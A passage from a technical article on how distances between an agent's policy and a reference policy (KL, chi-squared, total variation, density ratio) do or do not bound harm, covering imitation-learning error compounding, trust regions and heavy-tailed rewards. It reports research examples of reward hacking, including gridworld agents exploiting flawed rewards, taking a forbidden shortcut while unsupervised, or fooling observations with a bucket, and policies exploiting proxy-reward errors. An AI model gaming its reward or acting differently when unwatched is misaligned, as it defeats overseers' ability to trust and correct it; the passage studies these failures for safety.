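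Developers of language models commonly set γ to 1, since every answer eventually ends. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) briefly proves the matching identity for that case: the KL between whole answers equals the expected sum of the token KLs. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) extends it to answers of varying length by counting the end marker as a token. It also notes that the identity doesn't hold for a per-token average, which its own training method penalises. A long answer dilutes such an average, just as extra routine decisions did earlier.

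### Tools and conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two distances to diverge once developers trained language models over several turns of conversation or with tools. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) surveys this kind of training, in which an agent takes many steps in an environment that it only partly observes and that may respond unpredictably. Under the older method, an episode was one prompt and one answer.

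The state changes little within a single turn. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses each turn from a fixed starting history, to which the model adds one token at a time. Between turns, a person replies or a tool returns a result, so the next state is no longer certain.

The identity can hold despite this uncertainty if the state is the complete transcript, including every reply. Each transcript still has only one history. The probability that a person gives a particular reply depends only on the transcript so far, not on which model wrote the earlier turns, so these probabilities cancel in the ratio.

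The second condition is harder to defend, because the principal usually cares about the state of the world rather than the transcript, and many transcripts can lead to the same state. Suppose an agent manages a company's files and has a small chance each hour of deleting the only backup. Whichever command it uses, and whichever week it does so, the company is left with no backup. If the chance is 0.001 per hour under the reference policy and 0.002 under the agent's, the hourly KL is about 0.0004, but the chance that the backup survives 1,000 hours falls from 37% to 14%.

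### What a distance between occupancies misses

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the basic case for comparing occupancies. Reward depends only on the state and action, so an agent whose occupancy is close to an expert's receives a similar long-term reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a guarantee using the chi-squared divergence between occupancies.

To estimate the distance between occupancies, Laidlaw and colleagues collect episodes from both policies and train a neural network to predict which policy produced each state-action pair. The network's log-odds estimate the logarithm of the density ratio, and in the insulin simulator these estimates were close to the exact values. But collecting episodes requires running the agent, and the network gets no data about dangerous states that no episode reached.

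Even a perfect measurement ignores the size of the rewards. Take two invented insulin controllers:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Reward per step | Reference | Controller C | Controller D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | −2 | 50% | 20% | 49% |
| About 130 | −2 | 49.9% | 79.9% | 49.9% |
| Below 40 | −1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Controller C moves the patient between two equally healthy levels and loses nothing. Controller D loses 9.98 per step. The occupancy KL is 0.19 for C and 0.016 for D, so the harmless controller is about 12 times further from the reference. Chi-squared and total variation also place C further from the reference than D. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes reward into account by training the agent against an adversarially chosen true reward, and reports better worst-case performance than the occupancy penalty of Laidlaw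 and colleagues.

Harmless differences in route also increase occupancy distance. For example, a delivery robot might have a choice of two equally good corridors and spend half its time in them. If the reference policy takes the left one 99% of the time and the robot takes the right one 99% of the time, the total variation distance between their occupancies is 0.49, even though every parcel still arrives on time.

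For language models, differences in wording can also increase the distance between policies without changing the return. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) considers models whose text a program decodes into actions. The KL between two such models equals the KL between their decoded actions plus the average KL between their wordings of the same action. If rewards and consequences depend only on the decoded action, the wording has no effect on the return. Suppose the reference model uses four wordings of each command equally often, and the agent issues the same commands but always uses the first wording. The KL is then ln 4, or about 1.39, per command, although the agent loses no value.

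A penalty on harmless differences can hinder real improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four small gridworlds. In each one they trained a safe policy in a version with no opportunity to cheat, a second policy that exploited the flawed reward, and a third on the true reward. They then looked for a weight on the occupancy distance from the safe policy that would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. The weight has to be large enough that cheating is not worthwhile but small enough that honest improvement still is.

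In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes harmful rocks appear to be worth ten times as much as diamonds, no penalty weight worked in any of ten training runs, with either KL or the square root of chi-squared. In Absent Supervisor, where the agent can take a forbidden shortcut while nobody is watching, a suitable weight existed in every run or in about half of them, depending on how the researchers turned learned values into action probabilities. The test is demanding, and Opryshko and colleagues were proposing a rival method. A penalty that fails the test can still let an agent improve on the reference policy, as penalties did in the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues.

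Occupancy distance can also miss harm entirely if the recorded state leaves out information that affects the harm. Suppose the state includes only the patient's current glucose reading. Over five days, one controller lets glucose drop too low for 72 separate five-minute spells, and another lets it drop too low for a single six-hour stretch. Both patients are low for 5% of the time, so their occupancies can match exactly (ignoring the discount), though the long stretch is presumably far more dangerous. Including the last four hours of readings in the state would reveal the difference.

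Leaving actions out of the comparison creates a similar gap. Laidlaw and colleagues show that state occupancies are enough for their guarantee when the reward depends only on the state. But if an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the company's files don't change, so comparing file states would not reveal the leak. Recording more is not always possible. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026), for example, models a language-model agent as receiving text observations while the environment's state stays hidden.

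Opryshko and colleagues ran into this problem with their safeguard, which predicts how learning from a new experience would change the agent's behaviour and rejects the experience if the change looks bad. In their tomato-watering gridworld, a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The safeguard stopped the agent from exploiting the bucket only when they gave it a model of the tomatoes' true condition. A distance computed from what the agent sees would have the same weakness wherever a false observation looks like an ordinary good one.

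## Bounds when the stakes and the horizon are limited

A distance between policies does limit the loss if the principal also knows how much a decision can matter and how many decisions there are. In the simplest such bound, the value loss per decision is at most the reward range (the highest possible reward minus the lowest) times the total variation distance between the two policies' occupancy measures.

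The agent spends less time than the reference policy at some state-action pairs and more time at others. Each policy's shares of time add up to 1, so the total decrease equals the total increase, and this amount is the total variation. At worst, the agent moves all of that time from pairs with the highest reward to pairs with the lowest.

In the 100-decision example, Agent A's loss equals the bound. Agent A moves 0.099 of the probability at one decision in 100, so the total variation between the occupancies is 0.00099. All of that probability moves from an action that loses nothing to one that loses 1,000, and the bound is 0.00099 × 1,000 × 100 = 99 per episode. For Agent B, the total variation is 0.4851 and the bound is 48,510, but the loss is zero, so a large occupancy distance is no evidence of harm. A small one is good evidence that an agent is harmless, provided the range is modest.

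The bound is also exact for the haven and the trap, because the agent there shifts time only from the highest reward to the lowest.

### How an early mistake compounds

Before running an agent, a principal usually has only records of the reference policy, and can check how often the agent would have acted differently in the recorded states. To turn that frequency into a bound, we can compare the two policies in copies of the same episode with the same random outcomes. If they have agreed so far, they disagree at the next decision with probability ε, so the probability that they have disagreed at least once by decision t is at most tε.

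The two policies earn the same rewards until they first choose different actions. After that, the agent may be in states that no record covers, so the principal has to assume the worst. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most tε at decision t and at most εT(T + 1)/2 over T decisions. The bound grows roughly with the square of T because a longer horizon gives the agent more chances to make a mistake and leaves more time for each mistake to do damage.

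The table below uses ε = 0.001. Its third column gives the loss of an imaginary car that earns 1 per step on the road, swerves off a cliff with probability 0.001 at each step, and earns nothing from then on. The reference driver never swerves.

| Decisions | Bound on the loss | Loss of the car | Most there is to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.05 | 4.9 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,005 | 9,001 | 10,000 |

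At 10,000 decisions, the bound is vacuous because it exceeds the most the agent could lose. But the car does lose 90% of the available reward, even though it agrees with the reference driver 99.9% of the time on the road.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors compound in this way and derived a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* restates the bound as T²ε, which is 10 at 100 decisions instead of 5. The bound is larger because ε is now an average over the episode, so an agent could disagree only at the first decision, go wrong there with probability 0.1, and lose the entire 100.

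The same paper cites an example by Kääriäinen that resembles text generation. A program predicts the next item in a sequence and is wrong with probability ε when given the correct previous item. In use, its input is its own previous output instead. With ε = 0.001, its expected number of mistakes can be about 4.7 in a sequence of 100 and about 4,750, nearly half, in a sequence of 10,000.

With discounting, 1/(1 − γ) replaces the number of decisions. Sandhu and Parr quote the result that the total variation between occupancies is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest total variation between action probabilities in any state. In the haven, the action probabilities differ by 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and by 0.001 at γ = 0.999. The product is 1 in both cases, so the bound doesn't rule out the agent's drift into the trap, even as the action divergence shrinks.

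### Mistakes that the reference policy can repair

If the damage from one mistake ends quickly, the loss need not grow with the square of the horizon T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning* defines u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the reference policy makes every later decision. If the agent disagrees with the reference policy with probability ε, averaged over the states the agent itself visits, it loses at most uTε. The proof replaces the reference policy's decisions with the agent's one at a time, as in the performance difference lemma. Each replacement can add to the cost only where the policies disagree, and then by at most u.

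With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.5 out of 100 for 100 decisions and 50 out of 10,000 for 10,000 decisions, so the share at risk is half a percent in both cases.

This property is usually called *recoverability*. It holds when the reference policy, taking over after a mistake, returns within a few steps to the states it would have reached without the mistake. A good insulin controller can do this after a slightly wrong dose, but a driver can't after going off a cliff. In the driver's case, u is as large as the number of decisions left, so the bound is again T²ε.

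The bound requires ε, the rate of disagreement between the two policies, to be measured on the states the agent itself visits. An agent's rate of disagreement can stay at 0.001 on the states the reference policy visits even if the agent always disagrees with that policy in every other state.

DAgger, the imitation method described earlier, collects the data this requires. It runs the partly trained learner, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the existing data, and trains again. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the resulting policies loses at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the lowest average disagreement with the expert that any single available policy could have reached on the collected states. The drawback is that DAgger requires letting an unfinished policy act and having an expert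 available to label the states it reaches.

### Learning from whole episodes

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that under certain conditions a learner can avoid a loss that grows with the square of the horizon, even when it learns from recordings alone. Many researchers had thought this growth was unavoidable without interaction.

Their learner minimises the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each action the expert took. Developers train language models on text with the same loss. Summed over complete recordings, minimising it means choosing the policy under which the recorded episodes were most probable. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

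value loss ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n,

where R is the range of the total reward over an episode, N is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of recorded episodes. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.98% of R, whether an episode has 100 decisions or 10,000.

The proof uses the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, rather than the rate of departures per decision. An episode in which the learner copies every action has the same probability whether the expert or the learner is in control. The chance of at least one departure is therefore the same on the expert's states as on the learner's. In the older analysis, moving from one set of states to the other multiplied the loss by T. Here it adds no such factor, and the loss is at most R times the chance of a departure.

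Foster and colleagues improved the estimate of how much disagreement remains after training. The older analysis guaranteed only that the error per decision falls in proportion to 1/n. Their analysis guarantees the same rate for the chance of any error in a whole episode, which is a much stronger result when episodes are long. Any given disagreement is just as harmful as before. An agent that disagrees with probability 0.001 at every decision still goes wrong somewhere in 63% of episodes with 1,000 decisions, and the car in the table still loses 368.

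Among other conditions, the guarantee requires the learner to use the same rule, or at least the same parameters, at every step. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do this. If the learner instead learns a separate rule for each step, ln N grows with the number of decisions, and the bound again grows with the square of the horizon when every step has its own reward.

When the expert chooses at random, the loss in general falls only in proportion to 1/√n. To bring it below a fixed amount, the learner may need a number of recordings proportional to the square of the horizon, and Foster and colleagues prove that even interactive methods can't avoid this in the worst case. But the 1/√n term depends on the expected sum of the squared advantages of the expert's own choices, which is zero if the expert randomises only among equally good actions. In the 100-decision example, the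 reference policy's 99 coin flips add nothing to this sum, while its one chance in 1,000 of taking the unsafe action adds 999.

Foster and colleagues varied the length of a simulated walking task and of the Atari game BeamRider, and rescaled the rewards to keep the totals comparable. The gap to the expert shrank with more recordings but did not grow with the horizon, and in BeamRider it fell slightly. Small experiments on text generation gave a similar but less clean result.

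The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that a robot often has different senses and a different body from the person it imitates, so it can't copy them everywhere. Because it will make some mistakes, they argue, it needs to interact with the environment. Recordings of the expert can't show it where its own mistakes lead.

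### Actions on a continuous scale

All of these bounds depend on how often two policies choose different actions. That frequency is useless for continuous actions, such as a steering angle or an insulin dose, because a learner almost never reproduces a real number exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a case in which the learner's typical error falls to 1/n after n examples while its expected rate of disagreement stays at 100%. Rounding actions to a grid makes agreement possible again, but the rounding errors can compound.

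A natural alternative is to measure the size of the learner's errors. If action values change gradually with the action, the loss is at most a constant times the sum of the learner's errors on the expert's states. But this constant can be very large, even in systems that look safe. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially, both with no control and under the expert's control. They prove that for any method that produces a smooth, deterministic policy from recordings of the expert, there is such a system in which the loss over H steps is at least on the order of 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. Adding the same random noise in every state doesn't help, nor does knowing the true reward.

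The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own world stable, but its actions would make the other world unstable, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which world is real. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds but would imitate the expert poorly, while a learner that imitates well risks copying the expert for the wrong world. In the paper's simulations of a system of this kind, zero control and random control made larger errors than the trained imitators at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every policy that had learned from the expert.

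This worst case is deliberately constructed, and it can be avoided in several ways that its assumptions exclude. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary imitation in the simulations, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent the problem. If the system may be unstable, though, no method that learns only from recordings is safe in the worst case. The simulated walker of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions and showed no growth with the horizon, so exponential growth is not the normal outcome, but a principal still has to rule it out.

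### How far to move in one training step

Some training algorithms use a bound of this kind to choose how much to change a policy. They look for a change small enough that any loss the estimate misses can't outweigh the estimated benefit. The set of policies within the permitted distance of the current one is called the *trust region*.

As described earlier, the algorithm of Schulman and colleagues estimates a new policy's return from the states that the old policy visits. Their theorem limits the error of that estimate:

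new return ≥ estimated return − 4γA · D² / (1 − γ)²,

where D is the largest total variation between the two policies in any state and A is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action. (Returns here are plain discounted sums, without the factor 1 − γ.) If γ = 0.99, A = 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100. Changing the action probabilities by at most 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4, and changing them by 0.1 gives 396.

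If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals the old return. An algorithm that always picks the policy with the highest right-hand side therefore never lowers the return, as long as its estimates are exact. But its steps would be very small, so Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with their limit on the average KL divergence.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives a bound that uses the average distance between the policies. Its penalty is 2γB/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation over the old policy's states, where B is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average advantage. The bound still contains a maximum over states, but the maximum applies to the stakes instead of the distance.

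The reference policy's states are enough to bound the loss, even though they are the wrong weights for calculating it, because an agent can't reach unfamiliar states more often without first disagreeing with the reference policy in a familiar one. In the earlier example of the turn that leads to a dangerous state, records of the reference policy contain almost nothing about the agent's behaviour in that state, but they do show a disagreement of 0.499 at the turn. Multiplying the total chance of disagreement by the full stake of 1,000 gives a bound of 499. This is about ten times the actual loss of 50, but it is at least not an underestimate, unlike the figure of 0.598 calculated without the change in visits.

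Developers usually limit KL divergence, and *Pinsker's inequality* turns that limit into one on total variation, which is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The two coins at the start have a KL divergence of 0.0201, so their total variation is at most 0.1002, close to the true value of 0.1. Achiam and colleagues use the inequality to show that a policy update with an average KL divergence of at most δ can lower the return by at most √(2δ) · γB/(1 − γ)².

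The guarantee is very weak at the step sizes people use. Sandhu and Parr cite measurements that put the average KL per update at about 0.05 for both the algorithm of Schulman and colleagues and PPO. With γ = 0.99 and B = 1, the formula allows an update of that size to lower the return by as much as 3,130, in a task where the most that can be lost is 100. To guarantee a fall of no more than 1, the KL would have to stay below about 0.000000005. Sandhu and Parr reach a similar conclusion from a different bound, which permits a change of about 0.0025 at γ = 0.99. They estimate that the updates used in practice are at least 20 times larger than a guarantee allows.

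These algorithms nevertheless tend to improve steadily, most likely because few tasks resemble the worst case, in which every departure leads to the worst available states and the agent stays there for the rest of the horizon. Their success should therefore be credited to the nature of ordinary tasks rather than to the theorem. The same applies to safety limits. Achiam and colleagues let the designer cap a separate cost, such as one for a robot entering a forbidden area. Their simulated robots learned while largely respecting the caps, even though the proved limit on a violation contains the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)².

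That factor grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so tasks without discounting need another argument. For tasks that never end, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) bounds the change in how often a policy visits each state in the long run. The bound assumes that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does. The trap violates this assumption because an agent that enters it never leaves.

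### Trust regions for language models

Work on language models uses the same theory and has the same gap between theory and practice. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the bound with the largest total variation in any state. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the largest KL divergence for any prompt, then replaces it with an average over a batch "for tractability". If the policies differed badly on one prompt in 10,000, a random batch of 512 prompts would have about a 5% chance of including such a prompt. The constant in this second bound depends only on the range of rewards, but the horizon still matters because the KL is for the whole answer.

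*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives two bounds for answers of up to T tokens without discounting. If the reward is never larger than 1 in size, the penalty is at most 2T(T − 1) times the square of the largest total variation at any token. It is also at most 4 times the total variation summed over an answer's tokens, averaged over answers from the old model. If two models differ at only one position in a 1,000-token answer, by a total variation of 0.01, the first bound is about 200, which is vacuous, and the second is 0.04. The first bound can be tighter when a small difference is spread evenly over all the tokens. At 0.0001 per token, the first is 0.02 and the second is 0.4.

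Qi and colleagues also criticise how PPO enforces its limit. PPO uses the density ratio of the one token the model produced, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. An update that raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so PPO restricts it, although less than 0.01 of the probability has moved. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19, but the ratio is 0.81, which is within the range. Their method instead limits an estimate of the total variation or KL divergence at each token. In training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics, it was more stable than a common variant of PPO and reached higher scores.

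This reasoning is sound for mathematics problems because the reward for an answer has a fixed range. If that range is 1, moving 0.01 of the probability at one token can't change the expected reward by more than 0.01. But Agent A also made a rare action about 100 times more likely. PPO's rule would discourage that change in a single update, while a limit of 0.1 on total variation would allow it, because only 0.099 of the probability moves. If the action loses 1,000, the change increases the expected loss by 99. If the possible loss is unlimited, a limit on total variation doesn't bound the expected loss.

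## Bounds that depend on how rare and how extreme the bad outcomes are

KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and the density ratio, unlike total variation, are sensitive to how rare an outcome was under the reference policy, but some are much more sensitive than others.

Suppose the reference policy causes an accident with probability q, and the accident causes a loss of 1/q, so the expected loss is 1 for every q. The table gives the highest expected loss an agent can cause under each of four limits on its distance from the reference policy. The KL and chi-squared divergences take the agent's policy as their first argument.

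| Limit | 1 in 1,000, cost 1,000 | 1 in a million, cost 1 million | 1 in a billion, cost 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation 0.1 | 101 | 100,001 | 100 million |
| KL 0.1 | 37 | 11,900 | 6.8 million |
| Chi-squared 0.1 | 11 | 317 | 10,001 |
| Density ratio 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the KL limit, the agent can raise the probability of the one-in-a-thousand accident to 3.7% and that of the one-in-a-billion accident to 0.7%. The second accident is a million times rarer, yet its maximum probability is only about five times lower, because KL uses the logarithm of the density ratio, which is fairly small even when the ratio is huge.

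### Three bounds for Agent A

In the example of 100 decisions, Agent A made an unsafe action 100 times more likely at the one critical decision and lost 99 per episode. A principal who knew only that the KL divergence over the episode was 0.367 could use Pinsker's inequality to show that the total variation is at most 0.428 and so, with 1,000 at stake, that the loss is at most 428. The true total variation, 0.099, would have given a bound of exactly 99, so the whole overestimate comes from converting KL to total variation.

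The chi-squared bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product. For any quantity, such as the cost of an episode,

change in the average ≤ σ · √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity under the reference policy. The reference policy incurs a cost of 1,000 with probability 0.001, so σ is 31.6. The chi-squared divergence is 9.81, its square root is 3.13, and the bound is 99, the true loss.

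A cap on the density ratio gives an even simpler bound. If costs are never negative and no outcome is more than 100 times as likely under the agent as under the reference policy, then each term in the expected cost grows by a factor of at most 100. The reference policy's expected cost is 1, so the agent's is at most 100, which equals its true expected cost.

| Known distance | What else the principal must know | Bound for Agent A | True value |
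|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Range of costs | Loss of 428 | 99 |
| Chi-squared | Standard deviation of costs under the reference policy | Loss of 99 | 99 |
| Highest density ratio | Expected cost under the reference policy | Expected cost of 100 | 100 |

These bounds are not useful for Agent B, which made different choices at the 99 routine decisions and lost nothing. When decisions are independent, one plus the chi-squared divergence for a whole episode is the product of the same quantity for each decision. Agent B's factor is 1.96 at each routine decision, so its chi-squared divergence over the episode is about 9 × 10²⁸. Comparing occupancy measures avoids this multiplication. The same inequality then gives a bound of 99 per episode for Agent A and 308 for Agent B. Agent B's bound is no longer astronomical, but the comparison still wrongly ranks the harmless agent as the greater risk.

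The principal also has to estimate σ or the expected cost. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 recorded episodes contain no unsafe action. The estimate of σ would then be zero, and the principal would conclude that Agent A can't lose anything.

### When extreme outcomes are not rare enough

Agent A's worst outcome is a loss of 1,000. Some quantities have no maximum, and whether KL limits their average depends on the *tail*, the probability of exceeding a high value t. A quantity is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Financial returns are a familiar example. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

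Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can raise the average of a heavy-tailed quantity by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily small. One such policy raises the probability of exceeding a threshold t to c/t and leaves the relative odds of outcomes on each side of t unchanged. The average rises by roughly c or more, since a share c/t of the outcomes now lies above t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/p), where p is the old probability of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed quantity, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so for any fixed c the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

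Take a reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, which is a Pareto distribution with an average of 2. Under the reference policy, it exceeds one million once in 10¹² tries. Let the agent raise that probability to 0.00001. Rewards above one million average two million, so the agent's average reward goes up by 20. The KL divergence is about 0.00015. Higher thresholds make the mismatch worse:

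| Threshold | Agent's probability of exceeding it | KL | Rise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 20 |
| 10⁹ | 0.000001 | 0.000027 | 2,000 |
| 10¹² | 0.0000001 | 0.0000038 | 200,000 |

This can't happen with a light tail. Kwa and colleagues show that a limit on KL then limits the average too, and that the change in the average goes to zero as KL does. The change that raises the average most for a given KL multiplies the probability of each outcome x by e^(ax), for some constant a, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A light tail falls fast enough to keep the resulting average finite when a is small. For a normal distribution, the average can rise by at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations, which is about 0.017 when KL is 0.00015.

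The result carries over to language models. If the rewards of a reference model's answers are heavy-tailed, we can build a new model by multiplying the probabilities of all answers above the reward threshold by one factor and those of all other answers by another. Answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the two models' answers equals the divergence between their reward distributions. The new model's answer probabilities then determine its token probabilities. Kwa and colleagues add that KL divergence between occupancy measures has the same weakness as KL divergence between action distributions.

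### Heavy-tailed error and heavy-tailed harm

Kwa and colleagues' result is mainly about the proxy reward, which they write as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If the error makes U heavy-tailed while V is light-tailed, some policies have an enormous proxy reward and a KL close to zero, but their true utility is no higher than the reference policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But if very bad values of V are also light-tailed, a tiny KL allows only a tiny fall in true utility, so the principal loses hardly anything from the training.

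Heavy-tailed harm is more dangerous because the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm to the principal. If the numbers in the Pareto example measure harm rather than proxy reward, the agent at a KL of 0.00015 raises the expected harm from 2 to 22, and other policies at a smaller KL raise it by 200,000. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. An agent has no particular reason to find one unless its training reward favours the same extreme outcomes.

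With light-tailed errors, training can do well. Kwa and colleagues state that if V and X are light-tailed and independent and V has no upper limit, the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The normal distribution shows why. With a penalty weight β, the best policy multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(U/β), which is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). Since V and X are independent, the error factor has no effect on the distribution of V. If V has a standard deviation of 1, its average rises by 1/β, however large the errors are. (A best policy exists for every β only if the tails fall faster than any exponential, as they do here.)

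Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility, but optimisation still fails. V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. If we accept only outcomes with a very high proxy reward, nearly all of them come from large errors, so V stays within that middle range. (The paper puts the limiting average of V at 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because high values within the range need slightly smaller errors, but in either case V stops improving.)

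Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models' scores have. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, as did the smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence was about 2.6 above the chat model's average, and the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 and gain only 0.026 in average reward. In the Pareto example, a far smaller KL divergence produced an increase of 20.

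This is reasonable evidence that the two reward models had no extreme rewards that a policy could exploit while staying close to the original policy, though the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It is weaker evidence about later reward models or about agents that earn rewards in other ways. A light-tailed reward also doesn't strictly imply light-tailed errors, because two heavy-tailed quantities can cancel, but Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

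They also do not claim that training would usually find the policies in their theorem. When the objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty, they think the reward and the KL are more likely to both become very large, which allows true utility to grow. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed value. There, an agent with a very high reward can gain more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

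A developer can rule out heavy-tailed rewards by clipping them to a fixed range. This works well if the extremes are errors. But a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one, so clipping can create the misalignment the developer wanted to avoid.

### Matching the distance to the tail

Each distance limits the average of a quantity only if the reference policy's extremes are rare enough:

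| Limited distance | What must be finite under the reference policy |
|---|---|
| Total variation | The range of the quantity x |
| KL | The average of e^(ax) for some a above zero |
| Chi-squared | The variance of x |
| Highest density ratio | The average size of x |

The Pareto distribution above has infinite variance, so a limit on chi-squared divergence gives no bound on the average. If the density ratio is capped at 2, the average can at most double. If the tail were 1/t³ instead, the variance would be 0.75, and a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 could raise the average by at most 0.087. A limit on KL would still give no bound.

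Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, connect these measures through the *Rényi divergence*,

D_α(P‖Q) = ln( Σ P(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)]^(α−1) ) / (α − 1),

where the order α controls how heavily it weights large density ratios. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL divergence. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the highest density ratio.

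Some rewards have tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), up to scale. These tails are heavy when θ is below 1, though still lighter than any Pareto tail. For such rewards, a limit on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 provably keeps the average reward finite, while a limit on KL does not. The bound grows like the divergence to the power 1/θ, or roughly with its square when θ = 0.5. It is loose for small changes because it includes a constant that remains even when the two policies are identical.

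The best policy depends on which distance is limited. A KL limit gives the exponential weights described above. With heavy-tailed rewards, those weights add up to infinity, so no best policy exists. With a chi-squared limit, Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy drops every answer whose reward is below some threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far their rewards exceed it. An answer 20 points above the threshold gets twice the boost of an answer 10 points above it, compared with about 22,000 times under KL with β = 1.

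Theoretical work on KL penalties often assumes that errors have light tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), for example, proves guarantees for learning with an imperfect model of the reward, but leaves heavy-tailed errors to future work.

### A guarantee from an imperfect proxy

The chi-squared bound limits the loss, but someone who trains an agent on a proxy also wants to know whether the agent has improved. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee about improvement for a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r under the reference policy.

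Their proof starts by putting both rewards on the same scale. Let z be the true reward of a state-action pair, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and let z̃ be the same for the proxy. Now take the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, z̃ − r·z. Under the reference policy, it has an average of zero and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r², which is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under the agent is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. But that average is also the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Rearranging gives

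true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

with both gains in standard deviations.

In the earlier example of the haven and the trap, r is 0.5, the proxy gain is 0.083 and χ² is about 0.028. The formula gives a lower bound of −0.12 on the true gain. The true gain was −0.083, so the bound holds. Because the bound is negative, the principal can see that the proxy gain does not guarantee a true improvement.

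A positive guarantee is hard to get with a weak proxy. The same inequality shows that the proxy gain can never exceed √χ², and the agent must reach at least 87% of that ceiling when r = 0.5, or 31% when r = 0.95, before the formula guarantees any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks in which some policy improves on the reference under both rewards but the guaranteed gain is never above zero. Maximising the guaranteed gain is still safe in theory. The reference policy's guaranteed gain is zero, so the policy with the highest guaranteed gain can't have a lower true return than the reference.

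To use the formula, a principal needs the correlation, the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, and the chi-squared divergence between occupancies. They must also know that the agent never does anything the reference policy never does. To convert the result back into units of reward, they need the true reward's standard deviation too. The theorem requires the true reward only on the reference policy's behaviour, which people can record and score before the agent acts.

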